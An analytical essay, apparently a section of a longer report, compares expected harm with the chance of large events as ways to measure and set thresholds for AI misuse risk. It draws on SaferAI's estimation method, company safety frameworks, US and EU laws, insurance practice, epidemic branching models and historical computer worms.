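The mean of a sum is always the sum of the means, even when the harms are related. Suppose there are ten routes to harm, and each has a 1% yearly chance of killing 6,000 people. Expected harm is 60 deaths a year for each route and 600 in total, whether the ten events are independent or always happen together. The yearly chance of 10,000 or more deaths does not add up in this way. It is zero for each route alone, but for all ten it is about 0.4% if they are independent and 1% if they always happen together. (The problem is smaller when the threshold applies to single incidents, because the expected number of incidents above a stated size does add up across routes.)

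Analysts who add means must still count each loss only once. Anterola and colleagues point out that stolen passwords can be the first stage of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. They treat such routes as separate in their model for transparency.

Expected harm also lets analysts compare unlike risks, provided they measure both in the same unit. Anterola and colleagues measure cyber harm in dollars and biological harm in casualties. To compare the two, an analyst needs a value of a statistical life, the amount of money a government treats as equivalent to preventing one death. Anterola and colleagues avoid this conversion in their work on biological risk because people can reasonably dispute the value.

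Expected harm gives decision-makers a common unit for weighing a safeguard's cost against its benefit. Suppose a vaccine stockpile costing $1 billion a year would cut the deaths in a once-in-1,000-years event from a million to 500,000. It would save 500 expected lives a year, at $2 million each. The yearly chance of an event that kills 10,000 or more people would stay at 0.1%, so the stockpile would have no benefit by that measure.

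A mean also needs no cut-off. As Anterola and colleagues describe them, recent laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk partly by whether it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. That threshold separates an incident with 50 victims from one with 51, though the two are almost equally bad.

In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) make a related argument about industrial safety. An FN-curve is an exceedance curve for accident deaths, and a criterion line is a limit drawn on the same graph. They object that such limits are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions, and they prefer a rule that minimises expected disutility, meaning average harm.

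An invented example shows how a limit of this kind can mislead. Suppose that accidents killing $N$ or more people may happen at most $0.01/N$ times a year. One plant can have only one kind of accident, which kills 1,000 people and has a frequency of 2 in 100,000 a year. It fails, because the limit at 1,000 deaths is 1 in 100,000 a year. At a second plant, the frequency of accidents killing $N$ or more people equals the limit for every $N$ up to 1,000, and no accident can kill more than that. This plant passes, although its expected harm is about 0.075 deaths a year, compared with 0.02 for the plant that fails.

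### SaferAI's six-step method

Murray and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, have set out a method for estimating expected harm from AI. They developed it for cyberattacks and intend it to work for biological weapons and some other risks too. It has six steps:

1. Analysts choose scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. For cyberattacks, standard lists give 560 possible combinations, and the analysts keep a small representative set.
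2. They break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes per year, the stages an attack has to pass through, and the damage from a success.
3. They estimate these numbers for attackers who make little or no use of AI, relying on historical records where possible. This is the baseline.
4. They choose measurable indicators of what an AI model can do. So far these are benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, because trials with human users are expensive and soon out of date.
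5. Experts estimate how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. They give a best guess, a low value, a high value and their confidence in that range, then discuss their answers and revise them.
6. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and combines them, which gives a range of estimates for the total.

For an attack whose stages must all succeed, each draw applies the earlier formula for expected harm, with the chance of success split into stages:

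$$\text{expected harm} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts each} \times (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k) \times \text{harm per success},$$

where $p_1$ is the chance of passing the first stage, $p_2$ the chance of passing the second after passing the first, and so on. Suppose that 200 groups each make five attempts a year, the three stages have success rates of 50%, 40% and 50%, and a success causes $1 million of damage. Then 10% of attempts succeed, and expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI raises the second success rate to 60% and the attempts per group to six, expected harm is $180 million, so the uplift is $80 million.

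The breakdown lets people argue about individual numbers. In one check, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but one reviewer catching planted errors doesn't show that the other nine numbers were right.

The method also assumes that the inputs are mostly independent. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more people might attempt an attack if it became more likely to succeed, and that they do not yet model this link. Leaving it out can change the estimate a lot. Suppose AI is equally likely to be of little use, with 100 attempts a year and a 1% success rate, or very useful, with 1,000 attempts a year and a 10% success rate. The expected number of successes a year is the average of 1 and 100, or about 50. Multiplying the average number of attempts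 by the average success rate gives only about 30.

### A chance of damage and confidence in an average

Murray and colleagues say their method can support claims about the chance that annual damage exceeds a given sum, as well as claims of confidence about *expected* damage, like their $1 billion example above.

The two numbers can differ greatly. An analyst who knew that the risk was profile B would be 100% confident that expected harm exceeds 500 deaths a year, but the chance that more than 500 people die in a given year would be 0.1%. The difference mostly disappears when the harm comes from thousands of small, independent incidents, because each year's total is then close to the average.

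The method currently supports only the claim about the average. Each run of the simulation draws one value for every input, then calculates the harm without adding any further randomness. Murray and colleagues state that all the randomness represents uncertainty about the inputs, not variation in outcomes. If 90% of runs give a figure above $1 billion and the model is sound, the analyst can be 90% confident that the average is above $1 billion. To find the chance that damage in a given year exceeds $1 billion, the analyst would also have to vary which attacks succeed and how much damage each one does. Murray and colleagues mention this kind of two-level simulation as a possible extension but leave it out for simplicity.

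They also warn that the method probably underestimates total risk when harm has a heavy tail, because the experts' ranges cover uncertainty about the average and not the full spread of outcomes. They recommend modelling such risks separately. This seriously limits the decision-theoretic argument, which assumes that the mean weights rare disasters correctly.

### Expected harm in company thresholds

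AI companies publish thresholds for when a model needs stronger safeguards, but they word them very differently. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's threshold describes what a model can do, such as carry out a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target, while Google DeepMind's describes the harm that would result. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues.

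They illustrate the consequences with a test in which models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI classed the model as "High" risk and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold.

Anterola and colleagues therefore use expected harm as a common scale for misuse thresholds. An outside auditor could use it to compare companies' differently worded rules, and the calculation separates the harm that AI adds from the harm that would have happened anyway. To account for how a company releases a model, they multiply the additional harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for a model that anyone can download and modify. The same model can then be acceptable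 for use inside a company but unacceptable for public release. The calculation also helps identify what auditors need to measure, such as how often attackers get past identity checks.

The scale alone has not yet produced a threshold. For cyber risk, Anterola and colleagues propose stronger safeguards once a model can complete the simulated attack at all within a fixed computing budget. They say this trigger would stand even if their dollar estimates changed. For biological risk, they give no figures for the number of attempts or the harm per success, and conclude the evidence is too limited to set a numerical threshold.

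Google DeepMind comes closest to using expected harm in a policy. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The thresholds for cyberattacks and harmful manipulation use the same phrase. "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. This wording comes from version 3.1, published in April 2026, which was still the newest edition in late September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026). Google DeepMind uses these thresholds in practice, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model separately for each of the three kinds of misuse.

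Still, the phrase may not refer to a calculated mean. Google DeepMind gives no number for "severe" and no formula for expected harm. A model that has crossed a threshold can be released if safeguards have reduced "the increase in likelihood of harm" to an acceptable level, which is a test of the chance of harm. A new, lower tier is defined by the size of an attack, and covers weapons attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". On a strict reading of expected harm, enough of these smaller attacks would add up to the severe level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the new edition, criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgment with little external accountability. Publishing an estimate of expected harm would be one way to address that.

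### When many people die at once

The premise that each death is equally bad, no matter how many people die at once, is open to doubt. If a million people fell seriously ill in the same month, hospitals would run out of beds and staff, and patients with unrelated illnesses would die too. A large enough catastrophe could also permanently damage a society that would have coped with the same number of deaths spread over a thousand years.

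Treich and Rheinberger (2016), in *Catastrophe aversion*, ask how society regards one major accident compared with many accidents that each kill one person, when total deaths are the same. Rheinberger and Treich, in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define catastrophe aversion as a preference for a narrower spread of losses with the same mean. They reviewed studies of these attitudes from psychology, behavioural economics and the decision sciences, and found more evidence against this preference than for it. That weakens the claim that the mean leaves out something most people care about. It doesn't weaken the argument about overwhelmed hospitals, because the additional deaths there occur whatever people's attitudes are.

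Supporters of reporting expected harm can reply that analysts should count those additional deaths. Suppose that, once an event has killed 100,000 people, full hospitals lead to one death from another cause for every further direct death. An event that kills a million people directly then kills 1.9 million in total. At a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, expected harm is 1,900 deaths a year instead of 1,000, so the risk of this catastrophe counts as worse than 1,000 separate deaths a year.

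Permanent damage is harder to count, so an analyst must choose a weight for it. They could raise the number of deaths in each incident to a power slightly above 1. With a power of 1.1, a 1-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths scores about 4,000, and with a power of 1.2 it scores about 16,000. A thousand incidents that kill one person each score 1,000 in total with either power. It is hard to see what evidence could decide between 1.1 and 1.2, so the weight can be as arbitrary as a threshold, and it is less visible to readers.

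An analyst who applies weights to each incident will miss the extra harm when two incidents overwhelm the same hospitals in the same week. Applying the weights to the year's total would capture that harm, but the scores for separate routes would then no longer add up to the overall score.

If harm is scored in an extreme way, expected harm becomes the chance of a large event. Suppose a year with 10,000 or more deaths scores 1 and any other year scores 0. The average score is then the yearly chance of 10,000 or more deaths. People therefore need to agree on how to measure harm before they can use the rule "minimise the average" to choose which figure to report.

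A mean is also a poor guide to what to prepare for. If the risk is a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a million deaths, a plan for 1,000 deaths is unnecessary in almost every year and far too small if the event happens. Supporters of expected harm can answer that planners should compare the expected harm with and without each measure, which is a sound way to choose between plans. But that comparison depends on the chance and size of the large event, which planners can't work out from the mean alone. For instance, emergency hospitals that would save 50,000 people in such an event would save 50 expected lives a year, but they would save nobody if the same 1,000 expected deaths came one at a time.

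## The case for reporting the chance of a large event

Kaplan and Garrick define risk as the full list of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its probability and its consequence. They consider a single number, such as the mean, "not a big enough concept" to communicate risk.

However, Aven (2010) lists several competing definitions of risk, starting with expected loss, so analysts can't settle what to publish by citing a definition. The argument for publishing more than the mean has to rest on what readers can do with the extra information.

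### What readers can do with a curve

A reader who considers every death equally bad can calculate the mean from a complete exceedance curve that shows frequencies. A reader who gives extra weight to large disasters can apply that weight to the same curve, and a hospital planner can look up the chance of an event with more patients than beds. The mean alone is enough only for the first reader. Kaplan and Garrick explain how to reduce a curve to one score by assigning a disutility to each level of damage and taking the average, but they warn that this loses a great deal of information. A reader can accept the whole argument for minimising expected harm and still want to see the curve, since it also gives the mean.

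However, curves don't always produce a ranking. Kaplan and Garrick point out that two designs can have clearly different curves without either being simply riskier. The curves cross, for example, for the two outbreak measures with the same expected final size, 170,000 people. The chance of at least 200,000 infections is 29% if a health service isolates half of cases and 58% if it immunises half of the population. The chance of at least 400,000 infections is still 29% with isolation but practically zero with immunisation. Which measure is safer therefore depends on the size of epidemic that matters most. Kaplan and Garrick would then put the curves side by side and ask whether the preferred one is worth its extra cost.

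Analysts can extend the curve to harms of more than one kind. Kaplan and Garrick reproduce a table of the probabilities that a train shipment of spent nuclear fuel exposes at least a given number of people to at least a given dose of radiation. For 1,000 or more people, the probability is about 6 in a million at one dose and 0.7 in a million at a dose 100 times as high. A similar table for AI misuse could show deaths along one side and financial damage along the other, so analysts would not have to put a price on a life.

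Such curves became well known through the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US report that compared nuclear accidents with other man-made disasters such as air crashes and dam failures. Its critics objected mainly that the curves were very uncertain. Kaplan and Garrick responded by drawing a family of curves, one for each level of confidence. An analyst might be 50% confident that attacks killing 10,000 or more people happen no more than once in 1,000 years, and 90% confident that they happen no more than once in 50 years.

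Other critics objected that no list of scenarios is complete, which is as much a problem for the mean as for the curve. Kaplan and Garrick suggest adding a category for everything the analysts haven't thought of, and estimating its frequency from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. That evidence can be very weak. If all frequencies had seemed equally plausible beforehand, 50 years without such an event would justify 95% confidence only that its frequency is below about 6% a year. The upper limit for AI misuse would be higher still, because capable AI systems have existed for only a small part of those 50 years.

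### Limits on accidents that kill many people

Safety regulators often plot FN-curves on a frequency-fatality (F-N) diagram. Both axes are usually logarithmic because the values span many powers of ten. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, part of an engineering textbook, notes that lectures on risk often open with "risk is probability times consequences" and then show an F-N diagram, even though the diagram contains far more information than that product.

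If the limit on such a diagram is proportional to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of deaths, accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare. A type of accident that kills a fixed number of people and just meets the limit then contributes the same number of expected deaths, whatever that fixed number is. Some limits are steeper, such as a Dutch limit proportional to $1/N^2$ cited by Koessler and colleagues (they describe the decrease as exponential, but it is quadratic). Under such a limit, accidents with 100 times as many deaths must be 10,000 times as rare. For example, if it allows accidents with 10 or more deaths once in 100,000 years, it allows accidents with 1,000 or more deaths only once in a billion years.

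A steep limit expresses an aversion to large accidents that goes beyond the number of deaths. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* offers one argument for such an aversion, and questions whether expected deaths are a reasonable measure of an experiment's safety. It assumes that a community is risk averse, so that a gamble is at least as bad as a certain loss equal to its average loss. For example, a 1-in-100-million chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 80 expected deaths. If an experiment certain to kill 80 people would be unacceptable, this gamble must be too.

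On that view, a risk is at least as bad as its expected number of deaths. A risk-neutral person would also find the gamble unacceptable, but exactly as bad as 80 certain deaths. Since Rheinberger and Treich found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it, a steep limit needs a further justification, such as the additional deaths when hospitals are full.

Koessler and colleagues found that regulators' limits on the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, a 100,000-fold difference. Scope can explain part of such a difference, because a limit for one plant should be stricter than a limit for a whole industry. A widely used AI model is probably closer to an industry, since people all over the world can misuse it at the same time. Using any of these figures as a limit for AI therefore requires an argument about what the limit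 would apply to.

Evans and Verlander object that a plant can fail such a limit while another with more expected deaths passes. Their objection applies to the limit line, not the curve, because a regulator could publish each plant's curve and still decide by expected deaths.

### How insurers use both figures

Insurers that cover hurricanes and earthquakes routinely calculate both an average annual loss and the loss at a stated return period. For example, the 1-in-200-year loss is the amount that losses have a 0.5% chance of exceeding in any year. The name can mislead people into thinking such years come at regular intervals, but the chance of having at least one within a 50-year period is about 22%.

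Insurers use the average annual loss to help set premiums, which have to cover claims in the long run. They use the loss at a long return period to help determine how much capital they need to survive a very bad year. Solvency II, the European Union's insurance law, requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of years. An insurer with an average annual loss of $20 million and a 1-in-200-year loss of $600 million would go bankrupt in a year with the larger loss if it held only enough to cover the average.

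Insurers also draw separate curves for losses from the largest single event in a year and for the year's total losses. Estimates of AI misuse risk need the same distinction.

The loss at a single return period can miss a catastrophe. In profile B, which has a 0.1% yearly chance of an event that kills a million people, the 1-in-200-year loss is zero deaths, while the 1-in-2,000-year loss is a million. Swiss insurance rules reduce this problem by using the average loss over the worst 1% of years. For profile B that average is 100,000 deaths, because one in ten of those years contains the event.

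Governments face a similar pair of decisions, about how much to spend on prevention over the long run and how large an emergency to prepare for. They can't copy the insurers' practice exactly, because insurers have long records of losses and can limit by contract how much they will pay, and no amount of capital could make up for a million deaths.

### Risk thresholds for AI models

According to Koessler and colleagues, a risk threshold can consist of one pair of likelihood and severity, such as an expected value, or of several pairs, as on an F-N diagram. They found that thresholds with several pairs seem to be more common in regulation. This is modest evidence, because their review of industries such as aviation, nuclear power and shipping was not systematic. They also found no good general guidance on how to define a risk threshold.

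Anterola and colleagues cite the same paper as recommending expected harm as the "natural currency" for misuse thresholds, but Koessler and colleagues don't recommend this in it. They mention expected deaths only as an example of a possible unit. Their first example of a threshold limits how much an AI system may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage, which is a chance of a large event. They recommend that companies decide how much risk is too much, use that to set limits on what a model may be able to do, and then base most decisions on those capability limits, because estimates of risk are still unreliable. Anterola and colleagues' case for expected harm doesn't depend on the citation, but it loses a source of support.

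In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply Kaplan and Garrick's triplets directly to AI. They argue that a model's score on a capability test is only an input to a risk estimate, which should be expressed in units of likelihood and harm. They suggest one arrangement in which developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the risk models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. Most of the team work at SaferAI, which developed the six-step method for expected harm, so one research group can be interested in both the mean and the wider distribution.

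They also cite the United Kingdom government's National Risk Register, which already reports likelihood and severity separately. It places threats from pandemics to cyberattacks on a grid, with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. The categories are broad, but a reader can immediately tell an unlikely disaster from a frequent nuisance.

### What the laws require

California and New York define catastrophic AI risk by the size of a single incident. California's law, SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The enacted text, as copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that such a model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes:

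- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The harm must come from one incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* amended New York's RAISE Act to use the same definition, which also does not count falls in share value as damage. The codified text in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American think tank AEI.

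The single-incident rule excludes harm that is large only when added up across many incidents. Anterola and colleagues cite FBI figures for 2024, when the bureau received 859,532 complaints of internet crime with reported losses of $16.6 billion. That is about $19,000 per complaint, so a single incident would have to cause as much loss as about 52,000 average complaints to reach $1 billion. An AI model could double these losses without meeting the legal definition. The definition also seems to exclude a cyberattack that a person closely directs with AI assistance, however much damage it does, because the model would not be acting without human oversight.

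Neither law specifies how likely a catastrophe must be for the risk to count as "foreseeable and material", so the phrase could cover a yearly chance of 1% or 0.001%. Both laws require large developers to publish a description of the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, which may have several tiers. Developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, but neither law requires them to state a mean or a probability. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the level of detail in these documents among the choices that California makes at the start of implementation. Developers could therefore publish an exceedance curve under the existing laws, though they don't have to.

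The European Union asks about likelihood more directly. Its AI Act provides for codes of practice that take into account the severity and probability of systemic risks, as Koessler and colleagues note. Companies that sign the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to model these risks and to estimate the probability and severity of harm. But the Code leaves the form of the estimate open, so a company may give a range of probabilities for a range of damage in euros, which would be close to a point on an exceedance curve, or simply rate the risk as "moderate".

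### Three kinds of incident

An invented example shows what the mean and a threshold probability each leave out. Suppose AI misuse causes three kinds of incident, all independent of one another.

| Deaths in each incident | Incidents per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 10 million | 0.0001 | 1,000 |
| **All incidents** | | **2,100** |

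The yearly chance of an incident that kills 10,000 or more people is about 1%. Almost all of that chance comes from incidents that kill exactly 10,000, which account for less than 5% of expected deaths. The next table shows how the figures would change if a safeguard completely prevented one kind of incident.

| | No safeguard | Prevents 10-death incidents | Prevents 10,000-death incidents | Prevents 10-million-death incidents |
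|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 2,100 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| Yearly chance of an incident with 10,000 or more deaths | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| Yearly chance of an incident with 1 million or more deaths | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0 |

Preventing the 10,000-death incidents makes an incident of at least that size about 100 times less likely, but the mean falls only from 2,100 to 2,000. Supporters of reporting the chance of a large event would emphasise this result, because a reader who saw only the mean would hardly notice the change.

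By contrast, preventing the 10-million-death incidents cuts the mean by nearly half but lowers the chance of 10,000 or more deaths only from 1.005% to 0.995%. A regulator that looked only at this probability would see almost no benefit in a safeguard that removed the worst disaster on the list. A single threshold probability therefore has the same problem as the mean, because very different risks can have the same value.

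Publishing both figures doesn't fully solve the problem either. A safeguard against the 10-death incidents and one against the 10-million-death incidents would each leave a mean of 1,100 deaths a year and a 1.0% chance of 10,000 or more deaths. The first prevents about 100 small attacks every year, while the second removes a possible catastrophe that would probably never have happened anyway. Adding a second threshold, at 1 million deaths, is enough to tell them apart.

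### Several thresholds with a mean size for each

Supporters of reporting the chance of a large event can therefore answer the complaint about a single threshold by publishing several, along with the mean size of the incidents that reach each one. For the three kinds of incident together, the report would look like this:

| Deaths in one incident | Incidents per year | Mean deaths per incident of this size | Expected deaths per year from these incidents |
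|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 100.0101 | 21 | 2,100 |
| 10,000 or more | 0.0101 | 109,000 | 1,100 |
| 1 million or more | 0.0001 | 10 million | 1,000 |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two before it. The top row includes every incident, so it gives the overall mean of 2,100 deaths a year. Subtracting a row's last figure from the one above it gives the expected deaths a year from incidents between the two thresholds. For example, incidents with at least 10,000 but fewer than 1 million deaths contribute 100 expected deaths a year. Without the 10-million-death incidents, the mean size in the middle row would drop from 109,000 to 10,000, so the report would show the change clearly even though the frequency in that row would barely move.

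The mean size in the middle row is 109,000 deaths, although no incident in the example is that size. About 99% of the incidents in that row kill 10,000 people, and the other 1% kill 10 million. A mean size far above its threshold suggests that much larger incidents are possible and that the report needs another threshold higher up.

The thresholds are partly arbitrary. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, according to a California State Assembly analysis, which is twice the number in the final law. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) warns that a company might argue for a higher death threshold to put its system in a lower risk category and avoid stricter rules. In the example, raising the threshold from 10,000 deaths to 10,001 would cut the reported chance from 1% to 0.01%.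 Real incidents vary more smoothly in size, so the drop would be less abrupt, but the incentive would be the same. A regulator could remove much of that incentive by requiring every company to use the same thresholds, such as 10, 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million deaths.

Reporting the chance of a large event also requires more from analysts than reporting a mean. SaferAI's method, for instance, can't yet estimate that chance.

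In one respect, though, the chance of exceeding a threshold is easier to estimate than the mean, because it doesn't require knowing the size of the largest events. Righetti's estimate of the chance of an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths would hardly change if such epidemics killed 250,000 people on average instead of the assumed 2.5 million, but the estimate of additional expected deaths would fall by about 90%. An analyst who has some evidence about how often attacks might succeed, but very little about how many people they would kill, could publish the frequency and give a wide range for the mean size, so that readers know the mean size is less certain.

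## Where AI misuse spreads like an outbreak and where it does not

The results about take-off depend on each case being able to produce further cases, as happens with disease. Most AI misuse lacks that feature. No published work appears to make this objection, so supporting it requires checking the assumptions one at a time.

### Misuse without reproduction

A criminal who uses an AI system to write a phishing email may steal a victim's savings, but the victim doesn't then defraud someone else. The next fraud happens because a criminal decides to commit it. On average, one fraud therefore causes close to zero further frauds, and there is no chain of cases that could grow or die out.

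Some attacks do lead to others. Thieves can use stolen passwords in a second attack, and a ransom payment can finance the next one. If each fraud led to 0.1 further frauds on average, the formula for mean outbreak size would give 1/(1 − 0.1), or about 1.11 frauds for each original one. An analyst could account for this by raising the estimated number of frauds by 11%, without using a theory of take-off.

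A harm that doesn't reproduce also has no threshold like the one for a disease, where the mean outbreak size grows enormously as $R$ passes 1. If criminals make 2% more phishing attempts, with the same success rate and average loss, expected harm rises by 2%, whether they were making a thousand attempts a year or a million. There might therefore be no point at which AI-enabled fraud "takes off" for a regulator to identify.

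### "Large" as a chosen threshold

When $R$ is well above 1, the gap in size between small and major outbreaks provides a natural cut-off for what counts as a large event. There is no obvious reason for losses from fraud or hacking to divide this way.

An analyst who reports the chance of a "large" loss from misuse usually has to choose what counts as large. The costs of the NotPetya cyberattack give a small example. Russian military intelligence released NotPetya against Ukrainian organisations in June 2017, and it spread to multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) lists eight companies outside Ukraine and Russia that it hit directly, with reported costs of 15, 43, 92, 117, 180, 300, 400 and 670 million dollars. Five of the eight lost more than $100 million and three lost more than $200 million, and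 nothing in the list makes either threshold the more natural choice. Eight companies in one attack are weak evidence about cybercrime in general, and these are losses per company, not per incident.

### Attackers and defenders who learn

The simple branching process gives every case the same offspring distribution, but attackers and defenders keep changing that distribution.

In July 2001, one version of the Code Red computer worm spread slowly and the next spread quickly. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. Moore, Shannon and claffy traced the worm in *Code-Red* by recording which computers tried to contact non-existent machines in three blocks of internet addresses. The first version appeared on 12 July and chose its targets with a faulty random number generator. Every copy tried the same addresses in the same order, so new copies mostly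 found machines that were already infected or that they couldn't infect, and this version did little damage. On 19 July a version that differed only in its random numbers appeared and infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours.

The worm was programmed to stop spreading at the end of 19 July and start again on 1 August. The second outbreak reached about 275,000 machines in its first day, and the researchers attribute the smaller number to owners having repaired many machines in the meantime. An estimate of $R$ from the first week would have been far too low a few days later, and an estimate of the final size from 19 July would have been too high in August.

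This objection is weaker than it looks because it also applies to disease. People stay at home when an epidemic starts, and pathogens mutate. Epidemiologists still use the model for the first few generations, before anyone has had time to respond. It can be used in the same way for an AI misuse event that is over before the response begins, and some computer worms have spread much faster than any disease. Adaptation is a bigger problem for an estimate that covers a whole year of separate attacks, since criminals repeat what worked and give up what didn't.

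### What the records can show

Epidemiologists can estimate $R$ and $k$ from contact-tracing records, but there is very little comparable data on AI misuse. Murray and colleagues describe a lack of data on harm that anyone can link directly to AI systems. They treat biological weapons as an exception, because the absence of recent attacks at least puts an upper limit on their frequency.

More data exist on the early stages of cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues mention other research that drew on more than 12,000 real incidents in which attackers used AI. Records like these could help an analyst estimate how often criminals attempt each type of attack and at which stage they usually fail. But the records would not show which attacks led to others, so an analyst couldn't use them to estimate a reproduction number, even if one exists.

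### A random number of incidents, each of random size

A different model, which actuaries use for insurance claims, fits most misuse better. It combines the number of incidents in a year with the size of each one, and assumes that no incident causes another. The formula that Murray and colleagues use for expected harm multiplies the same two quantities, but it gives only the average, while this model also gives the probability of each possible total for the year.

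Let the number of successful attacks in a year follow a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$, and let $X$ be the harm from one of them. Expected harm is

$$E[\text{total harm}] = \lambda \, E[X].$$

For the chance of a large event, let $t$ be the size that counts as large. Each attack has probability $P(X \ge t)$ of being that large, so the average number of large attacks in a year is $\lambda P(X \ge t)$. Their number also follows a Poisson distribution, which gives a probability of $e^{-\lambda P(X \ge t)}$ that there are none. The chance of at least one is therefore

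$$1 - e^{-\lambda P(X \ge t)}.$$

The first formula depends on the average size of an attack, while the second depends only on the share of attacks above $t$. Two kinds of crime can have the same average size but very different shares above $t$.

The table gives illustrative figures for three kinds of cybercrime, one per column. Each has 200 successful attacks a year with a mean loss of $1 million, so expected harm is $200 million a year. Losses follow a lognormal distribution, meaning the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. The columns differ only in the width of that curve (a standard deviation of 1, 2 or 3).

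| | Narrow spread | Medium spread | Wide spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per year | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Median loss per attack | $607,000 | $135,000 | $11,000 |
| Yearly chance of a loss of $10 million or more | 40% | 96% | 90% |
| Yearly chance of a loss of $100 million or more | 0.003% | 9% | 21% |
| Yearly chance of a loss of $1 billion or more | practically 0 | 0.08% | 1.4% |

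An attack that costs at least $100 million is thousands of times as likely in the wide column as in the narrow one, although the mean is the same. Nothing in this example spreads like an outbreak, and there is no gap between small losses and large ones. The order of the columns also depends on the threshold. An attack that costs at least $10 million is slightly more likely in the medium column than in the wide one, but an attack that costs at least $1 billion is about 17 times as likely in the wide column.

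The model also distinguishes two ways AI could double expected harm. In the medium column, doubling the number of attacks without changing their sizes would raise the yearly chance of a $100 million loss from 9% to 17%. Doubling the loss from every attack without changing the number of attacks would raise that chance to 27%. The mean would be $400 million in both cases, so reporting only the mean would hide the difference.

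The warning about averages therefore doesn't depend on branching. A mean of $200 million is compatible with a 21% chance of a $100 million loss and with almost no chance of one, so anyone who rejects the comparison with disease still has to explain why the mean should be enough. The comparison adds one mechanism that can make expected harm and the chance of a large event diverge, and that mechanism matters only for harms that reproduce.

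### A contagious pathogen

The clearest example of AI misuse that spreads like an outbreak is the deliberate release of a contagious pathogen. Once the first people are infected, $R$, $k$ and take-off mean the same as they do for a natural disease.

Righetti builds this into the bioterrorism estimate. An attack has about a 20% chance (range 10% to 40%) of taking off into an epidemic, and the number of deaths after take-off is a separate input. In the scenario where AI helps with laboratory work and attack planning, it leaves both inputs unchanged but raises the number of people who could engineer a virus from about 89,000 to 981,000. The overall chance of an epidemic rises about sevenfold, less than the roughly elevenfold increase in people, because the additional people are on average less likely to attempt an attack than the specialists who could already do it.

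AI therefore acts only before the branching process begins. Expected deaths also rise sevenfold, from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, so an analyst can use either figure to express the relative increase from this uplift. The two relative increases would differ if AI changed how many people die in an epidemic.

Estimating the chance of take-off is harder for an engineered pathogen than for a natural disease. Outbreak records give $R$ and $k$ for known pathogens, but an engineered one could behave differently. The chance also depends on how many people the attack infects at the start ($m$ in the formula $1 - q^m$), which can't be estimated from natural outbreaks. Righetti's inputs therefore rely heavily on judgement. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model, and their median estimate for the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic was 0.6%, compared with Righetti's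 1.0%. Those figures are close for such a question, but the reviewers' estimates ranged from 0.1% to 3.3%, and people who start from the same model may well reach similar answers.

### Computer worms

Malware that copies itself also has an $R$, and for the Slammer worm we can work it out almost from first principles. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines in January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that in the early phase each copy sent an average of about 4,000 probes a second to random internet addresses. There were about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so roughly one probe in 57,000 reached a vulnerable machine, and each copy infected about four new machines a minute.

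At that rate the number of infected machines would double every 10 seconds. CAIDA, an internet research centre in San Diego, estimated the actual doubling time at 8.5 seconds, give or take one second. The rough calculation gives a slightly longer time, probably because 75,000 is a minimum.

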